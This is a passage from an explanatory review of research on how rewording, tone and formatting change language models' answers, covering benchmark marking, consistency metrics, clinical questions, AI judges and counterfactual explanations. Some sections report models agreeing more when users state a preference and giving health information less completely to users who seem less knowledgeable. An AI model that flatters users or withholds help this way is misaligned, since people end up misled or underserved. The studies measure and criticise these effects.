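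Geng and colleagues say that this susceptibility is "not necessarily a flaw", and their design supports that caution. When two instructions conflict and nothing else favours either, a model can reasonably use any hint to choose. One prefix, "Make this the sole focus right now", is an instruction about priority, so a model that follows it is doing what the user asked. Another, "I've been patient and understanding with you", is a much weaker reason to prefer bullet points. The experiment measures how strongly models respond to both, but it has no right answer, so it can't show that either response is a mistake.

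Programming tasks have a standard for judging answers, because the code must pass a set of tests. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) added eight framings from workplace psychology to two sets of such tasks and collected about 180,000 solutions from five open models. One framing, which begins "I am not asking you; you must complete this task" and threatens bad consequences for poor work, was associated with less correct and less secure code. The user wants the same program with or without the threat, so this is excess sensitivity. The researchers suggest that the models have learned which kinds of text tend to follow such language, and don't claim that a model feels pressure.

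Commands can matter in system prompts too. Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, translated a coding assistant's instructions into three other languages and found that the same rule could work in one language and fail in another. Rewriting one rule from a procedure into a list of what was "disabled" and "required" cut the variation between languages by 81 per cent. Mason attributes this to commands having different social force in different languages. But the list was also more explicit than the original, so greater clarity could also explain the improvement. Most of the improvement came from one of the four models.

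### Politeness in three languages

Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, tested five models from 2024 and 2025 with prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. The prompts ranged from apologetic requests to insults, and the study covers 22,500 pairs of prompts and responses. Each response got a score from 0 to 1, averaged over eight automatic measures. Averaging the published scores over the five models gives these results:

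| Tone of the prompt | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Deferential | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Blunt challenge | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Condescending | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Plain command | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

No tone was best in all three languages. In Spanish, every model scored highest with blunt challenges, such as asking whether the model seriously doesn't know something. In Hindi, deferential prompts had the highest average score, but only two of the five models scored highest with them. Earlier messages also affected scores. Llama 3's average score in English was 0.639 after a polite conversation and 0.578 after a rude one.

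These scores are a poor guide to how good the answers were. The eight measures cover qualities such as grammar, readability and conciseness, but not whether an answer is true. The readability formula was designed for English, which may partly explain the lower scores in Hindi and Spanish. The study is better evidence that tone affects the style of a response than that courtesy gets people better information.

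Fairness is another reason to keep tone from affecting content. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) points out that "please" is routine in British English, while Americans often avoid it, especially when one person has power over the other. A model that gave fuller answers to people who say "please" would favour some users for habits that have nothing to do with what they need. Human assistants may well respond to courtesy too, but that isn't a good reason for a model to do so.

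### Responding to a phrase or to what it implies

When framing changes a model's answer, the model may be responding to what the wording implies, or it may have a habit tied to certain words. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) helps distinguish these explanations by testing 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, where either option was defensible. The models could answer only yes or no.

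| Wording | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% |
| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | 41% |
| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | 68% |

Avoiding flattery does not seem to explain why a model would hold back when the user adds "right?". The word implies that the user already prefers Luna and wants agreement, so holding back could be a sensible response. But a model that held back for this reason should also do so when the user states the preference outright. "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" instead raised agreement by an average of 24 points over the neutral question, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Even the models that held back most after "right?" agreed more readily when the user stated the preference.

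A settled decision may call for encouragement and an open one for honesty. Parikh tested this by giving "I'm leaning toward Luna" to 17 models that had resisted "right?", and 15 of them agreed at least as often as they had with the neutral question. The resistance therefore seems to depend more on the form of the question than on the preference it reveals. The result also depends on the baseline. Average agreement was 71 per cent when the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?", and adding "right?" to the matching statement lowered it by 17 points.

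The "Can't I …?" variant needs a similar check. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to answer "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. A model that answers "Can I …?" and "Can't I …?" differently may be responding to the implication that somebody warned the asker, or only to the grammar. A tester could add a version that states the implied fact: "Someone told me not to take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets. Can I?" If the model is responding to the implication, it should treat this version much like "Can't I …?".

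Passing that check would show that the model responds to what the wording implies, but not that it should. The warning should affect how a reply begins, because the asker may be confused by conflicting advice. It doesn't change whether ibuprofen weakens blood-pressure drugs, so a model that became more permissive to please a disappointed asker would be wrong even if it had interpreted the implicature correctly.

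### Can "the same request" excuse any inconsistency?

The most serious objection to pragmatic equivalence is that no two wordings have exactly the same implications, so someone defending a model can always find a difference after seeing its answers. They can attribute a more cautious answer to "Can't I …?" to the warning in the wording, and a less cautious one to the asker's wish for reassurance. If the standard allows both explanations, no model can fail it.

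Testers can avoid this by writing down, before they run the model, which differences matter and how the answer should change. For the ibuprofen question, the list might look like this:

| Variant | What must stay | What may or should change |
|---|---|---|
| "ibuprofn" | All the advice | Nothing of substance |
| "Can't I …?" | The caution and its reason | Should address the warning |
| "Advil … antihypertensives" | The caution and its reason | May use technical terms |
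| Pharmacist's preface | The caution and its reason | Should name the drug classes; may omit "ask a pharmacist" |

In that case, a reply to the pharmacist that names drug classes passes and one that leaves out the caution fails, regardless of what anyone later says about expertise.

*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 60 low-risk health questions. It expanded them into 4,320 prompts by varying the language, the formality and how much health knowledge the wording suggested, along with features such as a polite opening. A checklist for each question listed the medical content a complete answer needs. Replies lost marks for missing content but not for using simpler words.

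Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave less complete answers and fewer concrete next steps when the wording suggested little health knowledge. Medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. The shorter answers still count as failures because the researchers had decided beforehand that these readers need the same information. Without the checklist, someone could defend those answers as suited to the reader. A model did most of the scoring, and on the three measures of missing information its scores exactly matched those of human annotators 73 to 83 per cent of the time.

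Keeping the facts fixed is harder when a rewording is long. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell 1,000 exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, and checked that every original fact survived. Twelve small and medium-sized open models were 9.6 percentage points less accurate with the patients' versions. In one case, "no hallucinations" became "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and most models switched their answer to a type of dementia known for visual hallucinations. The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinician's and often added relevant details, which could have justified some changes of answer. However, accuracy fell about as much where little had been added, so the extra details probably don't explain most of the drop.

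The newest models do much better on a similar test. In *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, Xia (2026) fixed the clinical facts of 400 real hospital cases, then rewrote each case in six registers, including anxious, dialectal and highly polite ones. For each of five leading models, among them Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, diagnostic accuracy varied by less than three percentage points between registers. The strongest three were right at least 96.7 per cent of the time in every register, so the cases may have been too easy to reveal a small effect. Each model also received the whole case at once, whereas in a conversation a patient's manner could influence which questions the model asks. The result is compatible with that of Xu and colleagues, since a model can reach the right diagnosis and still explain less to some patients.

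Xia also set a margin in advance for how much the wording of the replies could differ before it counted as a real change, and every register stayed within it. Three of the five comparisons with neutral wording showed tiny but statistically detectable differences, which a test for any difference at all would have reported as an effect. A common keyword check would have been even more misleading, because 6.85 percentage points of the clinical information appeared to be missing when the models had only used the patients' own words instead of standard medical terms. An advance list should therefore specify facts and let the model choose the words.

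Writing the list still takes judgement, and two panels of doctors might disagree about how much reassurance an anxious patient should get. Publishing it at least lets others see and dispute those choices before they know how any model did. Lists work less well for questions like the cat's name, where almost nothing must appear in every answer. Parikh's approach is more useful there, because a tester who thinks an implied preference justifies a different answer can express that preference in several ways and see whether the model treats them alike.

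## Do different answers to reworded questions show a fault in the model?

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that trivial changes to a prompt's formatting could shift a language model's test score by up to 76 percentage points. *Same Question, Different Answers* cites this figure as evidence against testing with a single prompt. Formatting can also change how models rank. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where numbering the options instead of lettering them completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

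A test score depends on the program that marks the answers as well as on the model. If the program misreads answers in one format but not in another, the score will change even when the model is right both times. Models were judged too sensitive because their scores changed when the questions and their right answers had not. Hua and colleagues argue that much of this reported sensitivity comes from marking errors.

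### When the marking changes and the answer doesn't

A common way to mark multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the options' labels, such as A and B, and count the most probable label as its choice. This works if the model was about to write a label, but if the prompt leads it to begin with "The correct option is", those probabilities may be a poor guide to the option it would have named.

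Programs often grade answers to open questions by looking for the words of an answer key. Suppose the key for the ibuprofen question is "Ask a pharmacist first". The reply "Check with your doctor or pharmacist before taking it" is right, but it gets a low mark because it shares few words with the key.

Hua and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing seven models from 2024 and 2025 on six benchmarks. They kept each question fixed and varied the template around it, using 12 templates per benchmark. The template tells the model what to do and how to format its answer. The researchers scored the replies in the usual way, then scored them again by having another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decide whether each one matched the right answer.

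With the usual marking, Gemma-2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, scored from 25 to 90 per cent on ARC-Challenge, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points. Guessing among four options gives about 25 per cent, so the score with the worst template reflected none of the model's ability. When a model marked the answers instead, accuracy averaged 90 per cent and the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

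Rankings also became more stable. The table shows how well the rankings of the four open models agreed between templates, where 1 means the same order every time.

| Benchmark | Usual marking | Marking by a model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the models' ranking still changed a good deal. Adding three company models raised that figure to 0.90, but the increase probably reflects the models more than the marking, since models are easier to rank consistently when some are much stronger than others.

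Rigid marking causes the instability, and an AI marker is only one way to fix it. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the usual marking program already treats equivalent expressions as equal, and it gave rankings as stable as the AI marker's (0.96 for both). People who checked a sample of the replies mostly agreed with the AI marker, and using GPT-4o-mini as the marker barely changed the ARC-Challenge scores. This suggests that the scores don't look stable just because a lenient marker accepts wrong answers.

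### Stable averages, unstable answers

*Same Question, Different Answers* reworded benchmark questions and examined the results for each question. The 13 models it tested included OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and open models with up to 32 billion parameters. It used two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two math benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500.

The researchers took more care than most to check that the rewordings kept the meaning. GPT-4.1-mini wrote them, following hints such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a casual tone". A filter removed any that shared at least 80 per cent of their words with the original. The researchers kept the rest only if GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, accepted them and an entailment model found that the original and the rewording each implied the other. Human annotators mostly agreed with the results.

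Marking errors like those Hua and colleagues found are unlikely to explain much here. For the factual questions, a mark counted only if at least three of four AI markers agreed on it. For the mathematical ones, a program treated equivalent numbers, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same answer.

Average accuracy over all wordings was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original questions, and always within 7.3. To see what such an average can hide, suppose a model answers ten questions, each in its original wording and two rewordings.

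| Question | Original | Rewording A | Rewording B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | right | right |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 6 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 7 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 8 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 9 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | right | right |
| **Total right** | **6** | **6** | **6** |

On half the questions, whether the model is right depends on the wording. Its accuracy is still 60 per cent for every wording, because the losses on some questions cancel the gains on others. A study that reported only averages would therefore make the model look perfectly stable.

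*Same Question, Different Answers* uses several measures to make this visible:

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Right answers across all wordings | 60% |
| Mismatch rate | Questions where the original's result differs from the most common result | 30% |
| Conflict rate | Questions with at least two different results | 50% |
| Right on at least one | Questions the model gets right in some wording | 90% |
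| Right on all | Questions the model gets right in every wording | 40% |

The paper calls the difference between the last two, 50 points here, the reliability gap.

Real models behaved much like the one in the example. The table shows how much accuracy changes when each question's most common result replaces its original one, followed by the mismatch and conflict rates.

| Model and benchmark | Change in accuracy | Mismatch | Conflict |
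|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | +0.1 | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | −0.4 | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 0.0 | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, GSM8K | −2.4 | 17.7% | 47.6% |

The rates in the last two rows are close to the highest in the study. Larger models were generally more consistent, as were models that wrote out their reasoning first.

On the factual benchmarks, a reply could be right, wrong or "not attempted", so a model that answers one wording wrongly and says "I don't know" to another counts as conflicting, although it was never right. Qwen3 1.7B had a conflict rate of 47 per cent on SimpleQA but was right only about 1 per cent of the time. Even if each question had ten wordings and every right answer fell on a different question, only about a tenth of the questions would have a right answer. Most of the conflicts must therefore have been between a wrong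 answer and no answer.

Some of the remaining instability may come from faulty rewordings. GPT-4.1-mini wrote and judged the rewordings and was also one of the models tested, so the judge and the tested model could make the same mistakes. The researchers therefore repeated the GSM8K analysis using only rewordings that GPT-5 had also approved. They conclude that the pattern held, and it did for the weaker models. Llama 3 8B's mismatch rate, for example, fell only from 13.7 to 13.1 per cent. But GPT-4.1's rate fell from 3.1 to 2.0 per cent, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7 to 1.4 per cent. Faulty rewordings may account for a substantial part of the apparent inconsistency of strong models on easy problems.

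### Two papers that mostly agree

Hua and colleagues and *Same Question, Different Answers* both found that rewording questions changes many individual answers but has little effect on average scores when the marking is sound. They interpret these similar results differently. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of marking, whereas *Same Question, Different Answers* describes an "illusion of stability".

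*Flaw or Artifact?* reports the second finding in its check on the AI marker, where it is easy to miss. For each benchmark, annotators marked one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The table shows how often the model was either right every time or wrong every time.

| Benchmark | Model | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
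| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |

Hua and colleagues describe these rates as notably high and take them as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. But the same rates mean that results varied on 27 per cent of the questions overall, and on nearly half of those from GPQA Diamond. Gemma-2's results on ARC-Challenge are a real instance of the ten-question example. Its accuracy barely changed between templates, yet its answers to about one question in seven switched between right and wrong.

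Both papers tested GPT-4.1-mini on similar material. On SimpleQA, its results varied on 12 per cent of questions when the template changed and on 18 per cent when the question was reworded. On competition mathematics, the figures were 32 per cent for templates and 7.5 per cent for rewordings. The paper with the more reassuring conclusion therefore did not find consistently steadier answers. The samples were small and the numbers of wordings differed, so these figures don't establish which kind of change matters more.

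Which result matters depends on what the test is for. A developer choosing between two models can rely mostly on average accuracy, if the answers are graded correctly. But someone who asks about ibuprofen once gets only one answer, and if it is wrong, it doesn't help them that the model answers correctly when another person words the question differently.

### What "right on at least one wording" measures

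*Same Question, Different Answers* interprets a right answer to even one wording of a question as a sign that the model has the knowledge but sometimes fails to retrieve it. Its reasoning is that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the answer could be almost anything. If a model names the right city out of thousands, it has probably learned the fact. In some cases, counting such answers would have credited a model with a further 30 per cent of the questions.

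This inference is reasonable for obscure names and dates, but weaker when there are only a few plausible answers, or when a small model reaches the right number by a method that usually fails. The gap between being right at least once and being right every time also depends on how many wordings the tester tries. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of being right on each wording, independently of the others. With nine wordings, it will almost certainly be right at least once, but it will be right on all nine only 13 per cent of the time (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13). The gap is then 87 points, although no wording is harder than another. With two wordings, the same model would have a gap of 32 points. Gaps from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same number of wordings.

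The researchers tried to recover the missing knowledge by having models reword each question before answering. On SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more right answers. In five of the six, however, wrong answers increased by more than right ones, because the models declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent and its wrong ones from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent, so a smaller share of the answers it gave were right. GPT-4.1 is better evidence that rewording can recover knowledge, as its right answers rose from 39.4 to 41.8 per cent while its wrong ones stayed at about 50 per cent.

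### Clinical questions

Medical questions are a stricter test because a clinician can check whether a rewording has changed the case. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) reworded 200 multiple-choice questions in ten ways each, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. They filtered the rewordings with three entailment models and two AI judges, and a clinician reviewed those the entailment models had passed. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,761 remained.

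The 16 models tested were open and small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model and the question set, 7 to 17 per cent of rewordings changed the chosen answer. Models got 15 to 37 per cent of questions right in some wordings and wrong in others. This second figure can be higher for the same model because each question had up to ten rewordings, any of which could change the answer.

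Some kinds of rewording consistently changed more answers than others. Changing how the question was framed usually had the largest effect, and using everyday language also changed many answers, especially on the harder set. Expanding an abbreviation or switching from active to passive voice mattered less. A pattern that recurs across models and questions is better evidence of a wording effect than scattered changes, which could come from questions where the model was close to guessing.

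Alkaeed and colleagues read the answers from the probabilities of the option letters, the method that Hua and colleagues criticise, but they kept the template the same and changed only the question, so a mismatch of format is less likely to explain the varying results. They also ran compressed versions of the models to save memory. For Llama 3.1 8B on the easier set, the share of questions with varying results was 20 per cent with compression and 12 per cent at full precision, but the difference was smaller for most other models and sometimes reversed.

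Consistency was a poor guide to accuracy. On the harder set, Qwen2.5 1.5B varied its answers on the fewest questions but was right only 29 per cent of the time, where guessing among five options would give 20 per cent. The most accurate model, a biomedical version of Qwen3 8B, was right 72 per cent of the time but varied its answers on the most questions.

### How often would the answer have changed anyway?

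A changed answer may be sampling noise rather than an effect of the new wording. Suppose a model gives a cautious reply to the ibuprofen question in 80 per cent of runs, and to the Advil version in 60 per cent. If a tester runs each once, the chance that one reply is cautious and the other is not is

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44.

A run of the original question and a run of the Advil version would disagree 44 per cent of the time. But two runs of the original would disagree 32 per cent of the time, and two runs of the Advil version 48 per cent, which averages 40 per cent. Only 4 points of the 44 are therefore due to the wording.

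*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) used this subtraction to test 25 models as judges of text. The models had four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two replies. Each model saw each item four times, twice with each of two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

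On all four tasks, the judges' answers agreed less often when a question was reworded than when the same wording was repeated. Agreement fell by an average of 18.1 percentage points for coherence, 5.7 for truth, 4.5 for the choice of reply and 3.4 for relevance. Models from one company often share training data and methods, so their results are not independent evidence. After the researchers accounted for this, only the drops for coherence and truth were clearly above 2 points, the size they considered practically meaningful.

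The coherence result is less alarming than it looks. A five-point scale gives a judge more chances to change its rating, and most of the disagreements were by a single point. When the researchers merged the ratings into "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points. They also didn't have anyone independently check that the 40 pairs of instructions called for the same judgement, and two descriptions of coherence could set slightly different standards. Subasic and colleagues likewise found that rewording a judging prompt matters most when the judge scores general quality.

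The coherence scores of four judges show why both comparisons are necessary:

| Judge | Agreement, same wording | Agreement, different wording | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0% | 66.8% | 33.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.6% | 73.6% | 18.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.2% | 72.0% | 2.2 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro loses the least agreement when the prompt is reworded, but it also changed its rating on about a quarter of items when the prompt was unchanged, even at temperature zero. Because its agreement with itself was already low, rewording had less room to reduce it. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results where agreement on the same wording is below 90 per cent. They saw the same effect when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent it 50 items at a time. On coherence, its agreement with itself on the same wording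 fell from 99.8 to 68.4 per cent, and the apparent loss from rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points.

The mathematics explains why noise can hide an effect. If p is the probability of a particular answer under one wording and q its probability under the other, the expected loss of agreement is

½ × the sum of (p − q)² over all possible answers.

In the ibuprofen example, this is ½ × (0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.04, the 4 points found above. Squaring makes a moderate shift look small, but a fall in cautious answers from 80 to 60 per cent would matter a great deal to patients, since one more in five would miss the warning. Running each wording many times and reporting the two percentages is therefore better than reporting only how often pairs of answers disagree.

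Several of these studies set the temperature to zero, but that doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the model is choosing between two first words, and only one leads to a cautious reply. At temperature zero it always picks the more probable word. If the probability of the cautious word falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the reply stays cautious, but a much smaller fall, from 51 to 49 per cent, changes it. A changed answer at temperature zero may therefore mean only that the two words were almost equally probable, in which case almost any edit could have changed the answer. One check is to compare the effect of rewording with that of an edit that should matter even less, such as an extra space.

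Majority votes also need a baseline for how often they change by chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of replies, 50 times each. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The order of the replies varied between runs, so some of this may reflect a preference for whichever came first. A further test used ten questions, with 20 runs per template, and the majority verdict differed in a quarter of cases when the template was reworded. Some of these changes may be chance, because the replies were deliberately close in quality. A judge with no preference between them would produce different majorities in about half of such comparisons even if the template stayed the same. A second set of 20 runs with the original template would show how much of the 25 per cent is chance.

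*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) provides the clearest recent example of answers that vary without a detectable wording effect. The researchers asked models which of two things to deal with first when a person or animal is at little risk and an object is about to be damaged. In one case, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water and an e-book reader has fallen in beside it. The researchers had another model reword 285 such prompts and kept the 262 that two AI judges accepted. Four models answered each version four times. The table shows how often they chose the person or animal.

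| Model | Original | Reworded | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −22.3 to +9.8 |

Every interval includes zero, so Li and colleagues found no reliable shift. Individual answers were much less stable. When DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi were each given exactly the same text four times, each model made both choices at least once on 35 to 38 per cent of the original prompts. A tester who ran each wording once would have seen many changed decisions and might have blamed the rewording.

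The study does not rule out an effect of wording. For Jev, the data are compatible with a fall of 22 points. All four comparisons also use averages, so opposite shifts on different prompts could cancel out. Four runs are too few to estimate the effect on a single prompt. If a model chooses the dog in one run out of four with the original wording and two out of four with the new one, the difference could easily be due to chance.

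A model's answers can vary without showing a fault. Li and colleagues do not treat saving the e-book reader first as the morally right choice, and a model may reasonably choose either option. But when a question has one right answer, a model that is right in one run and wrong in another has made a mistake, whether the difference came from the wording or from chance.

The cause still matters, because it determines what will help. Suppose a model correctly advises caution about ibuprofen in 80 per cent of runs, however the question is worded. Taking the majority answer from 11 runs would raise that to about 99 per cent. But if a model advises caution in only 30 per cent of runs when the question mentions Advil, the majority answer would be right about 8 per cent of the time. Taking the majority would then make the model's answers more consistent but less often correct.

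## Which small change explains a decision?

Consistency tests use rewordings that should leave a model's answer unchanged, whereas a counterfactual explanation accounts for a decision by describing a small change to the input that would have reversed it. For example, if a bank's software turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000, the explanation might be that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. This gives the applicant useful information without requiring them to know how the software works.

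### The nearest input with a different outcome

The idea comes from philosophy. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis argued that a sentence like "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" is true if kangaroos topple over in the possible worlds where they have no tails but which otherwise differ from ours as little as possible. Worlds where kangaroos also walk on crutches differ from ours more than necessary, so they don't count. Philosophers still disagree about how to measure how close a possible world is to ours.

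Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, applied the idea to automated decisions. If x is the original input, f(x) is the model's decision and d is a measure of distance, the explanation is the input x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

When the model's output is a number, their program looks for the x′ that minimises

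λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises missing that output, and the second penalises moving away from the original input. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. This works well for quantities such as income, which a program can adjust by tiny amounts. Text changes in jumps, so programs usually try out candidate edits instead.

A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the other outcome when it receives x′ as a new input. It is minimal if no valid input is nearer. Checking validity takes one run of the model, or a few if its answers vary. Only minimality depends on d, and proving it means ruling out every nearer input, which is rarely possible for ordinary text.

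Wachter and colleagues point out that the same calculation produces adversarial pictures, such as those an image network labelled "ostrich". The nearest picture with a different label usually differs in ways nobody can see, so it explains very little. They conclude that a counterfactual must be realistic as well as near. In text, the smallest change that reverses a decision might be a typo, which an engineer would want to know about but a loan applicant couldn't use.

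### How the distance chooses the reason

Suppose a classifier labels this sentence from a film review as negative: "It is a long, slow film about war." Two edits would each reverse the label.

| Edit | Characters changed | Cosine distance | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "war" becomes "art" | 2 | 0.15 | The film's subject |
| "slow" becomes "unhurried" | 9 | 0.03 | The word for its pace |

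The character counts are exact. The cosine distances (one minus the cosine similarity) are made up, but an encoder could well place two words for the same pace closer together than two different subjects.

The first edit is nearer by edit distance, so the explanation is that the review would have counted as positive if the film had been about art. A reader would suspect that the classifier marks down films about war, a fault its developers should fix. Replacing "slow" with "unhurried" is nearer by embedding distance, so the explanation is that the classifier took "slow" as a criticism, which is a defensible reading. Both explanations are true, and the choice of distance only determines which one the reader sees. The two edits tie if distance is the number of changed words.

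Neither edit reveals whether the label ought to have changed. That takes people who know the right labels, as with contrast sets.

Wachter and colleagues found the same dependence on distance in real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance test score and their race. They then asked what would have given each student an average prediction. For one student with a below-average prediction, three distances gave these answers:

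| Distance | Grade average | Entrance test |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The unadjusted distance counts one grade point the same as one test point, although a grade point is a far bigger step. The resulting explanation is therefore that the student's grades were too low and needed to average 8.4, on a scale that normally ends near 4. With the other two distances, the explanation is mostly or entirely the test score. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes the general problem that the numerical scales of different features often don't correspond in any meaningful way.

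For both black students in the sample, all three distances produced a counterfactual that changed the student's race to white. This is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues stress, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the outcome.

### Asking a model for its own nearest counterfactual

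A language model can write counterfactuals for its own predictions. If a model predicts that a patient has heart disease, a doctor could ask it what would have to be different about the patient for it to predict no heart disease. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such answers are valid, meaning the change alters the model's prediction, and minimal, meaning the change is no larger than necessary.

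Nobody can check every text near a given one, so the researchers built three datasets small enough to check completely. One described people only by age (80 values) and education (24 levels), which gives 1,920 possible people. The model read each description as ordinary text and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000. The other two datasets described 1,600 houses and 1,936 patients, with four features each. Once a model had judged every case, the researchers could find, for any case, the nearest one with the opposite prediction. The predictions didn't need to be accurate, because the test compared the model's explanations only with its own decisions.

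They measured distance by Gower's method, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. The ranges therefore determine how much a change in one feature counts relative to a change in another. Bedrooms ranged from 1 to 5 and floor area from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so one extra bedroom counts as much as 2,375 extra square feet, though a home buyer might weigh them differently.

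The seven models included GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each model first revised the input without being told to keep the change small. In a separate test, it then made the smallest change that would reverse its prediction. The first two columns of figures are averages over the models.

| Data | Valid, any change | Valid, smallest change | Exact nearest case, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 32% |
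| House prices | 96% | 20% | 24% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 19% |

Without the instruction, the models usually reversed their predictions by changing far more than they needed to. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46 per cent of its answers were the largest house in the data, with the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. That is like telling the loan applicant that an income of a million pounds would have been enough. When the models tried to make the smallest change, they usually changed too little to reverse the prediction, so their explanations were false, which is worse than being excessive.

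Mayne and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on Gower's method. They tested Llama 3.3 70B with four distances, including one based on sentence embeddings. All four gave the same pattern, with every unrestricted change valid but only 12 to 15 per cent of the supposedly smallest ones. However, the average excess, meaning how much further the model went than it needed to, varied a great deal. As a share of the greatest distance in the data, it was 0.10 for squared differences, about 0.14 for absolute differences and for Gower's method, and 0.58 for embeddings. (The paper says these figures come from the house data, but the Gower results match its income results exactly.)

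Those figures are for unrestricted changes, where the prompt doesn't mention distance, so the model presumably gave the same answers each time. If so, the conclusion that models overshoot is sound, but whether the overshoot is a tenth of the possible distance or more than half depends only on the distance measure chosen.

### Why the models missed

Mayne and colleagues considered three explanations. One was that the model's decisions were too unstable to have a definite boundary. They reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B and found that its predictions varied only within a narrow band. Of the counterfactuals that had failed to reverse the prediction, 91 per cent failed under all 50 wordings.

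Another possible explanation was that the models couldn't calculate the distance. When they had to pick the nearest of four houses, the three reasoning models were right at least 98 per cent of the time, and the others 58 to 72 per cent. Poor arithmetic may therefore have held back the weaker models, but it can't explain o3's failures.

The most likely explanation is that the models didn't try to predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning, which covered what makes houses expensive in general but never considered what the model itself would say about the revised house. Telling the model to predict its own answer for at least five candidates raised validity only from 21 to 23 per cent. Training does little to encourage this skill, because it rewards good answers, not correct forecasts of what the model would answer in another conversation.

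These failures are not evidence against counterfactual explanations themselves. The researchers easily found the nearest counterfactuals by running the model on every case. A developer who wants to explain a decision based on a few features can do the same without asking the model for a counterfactual.

### A more encouraging result from film reviews

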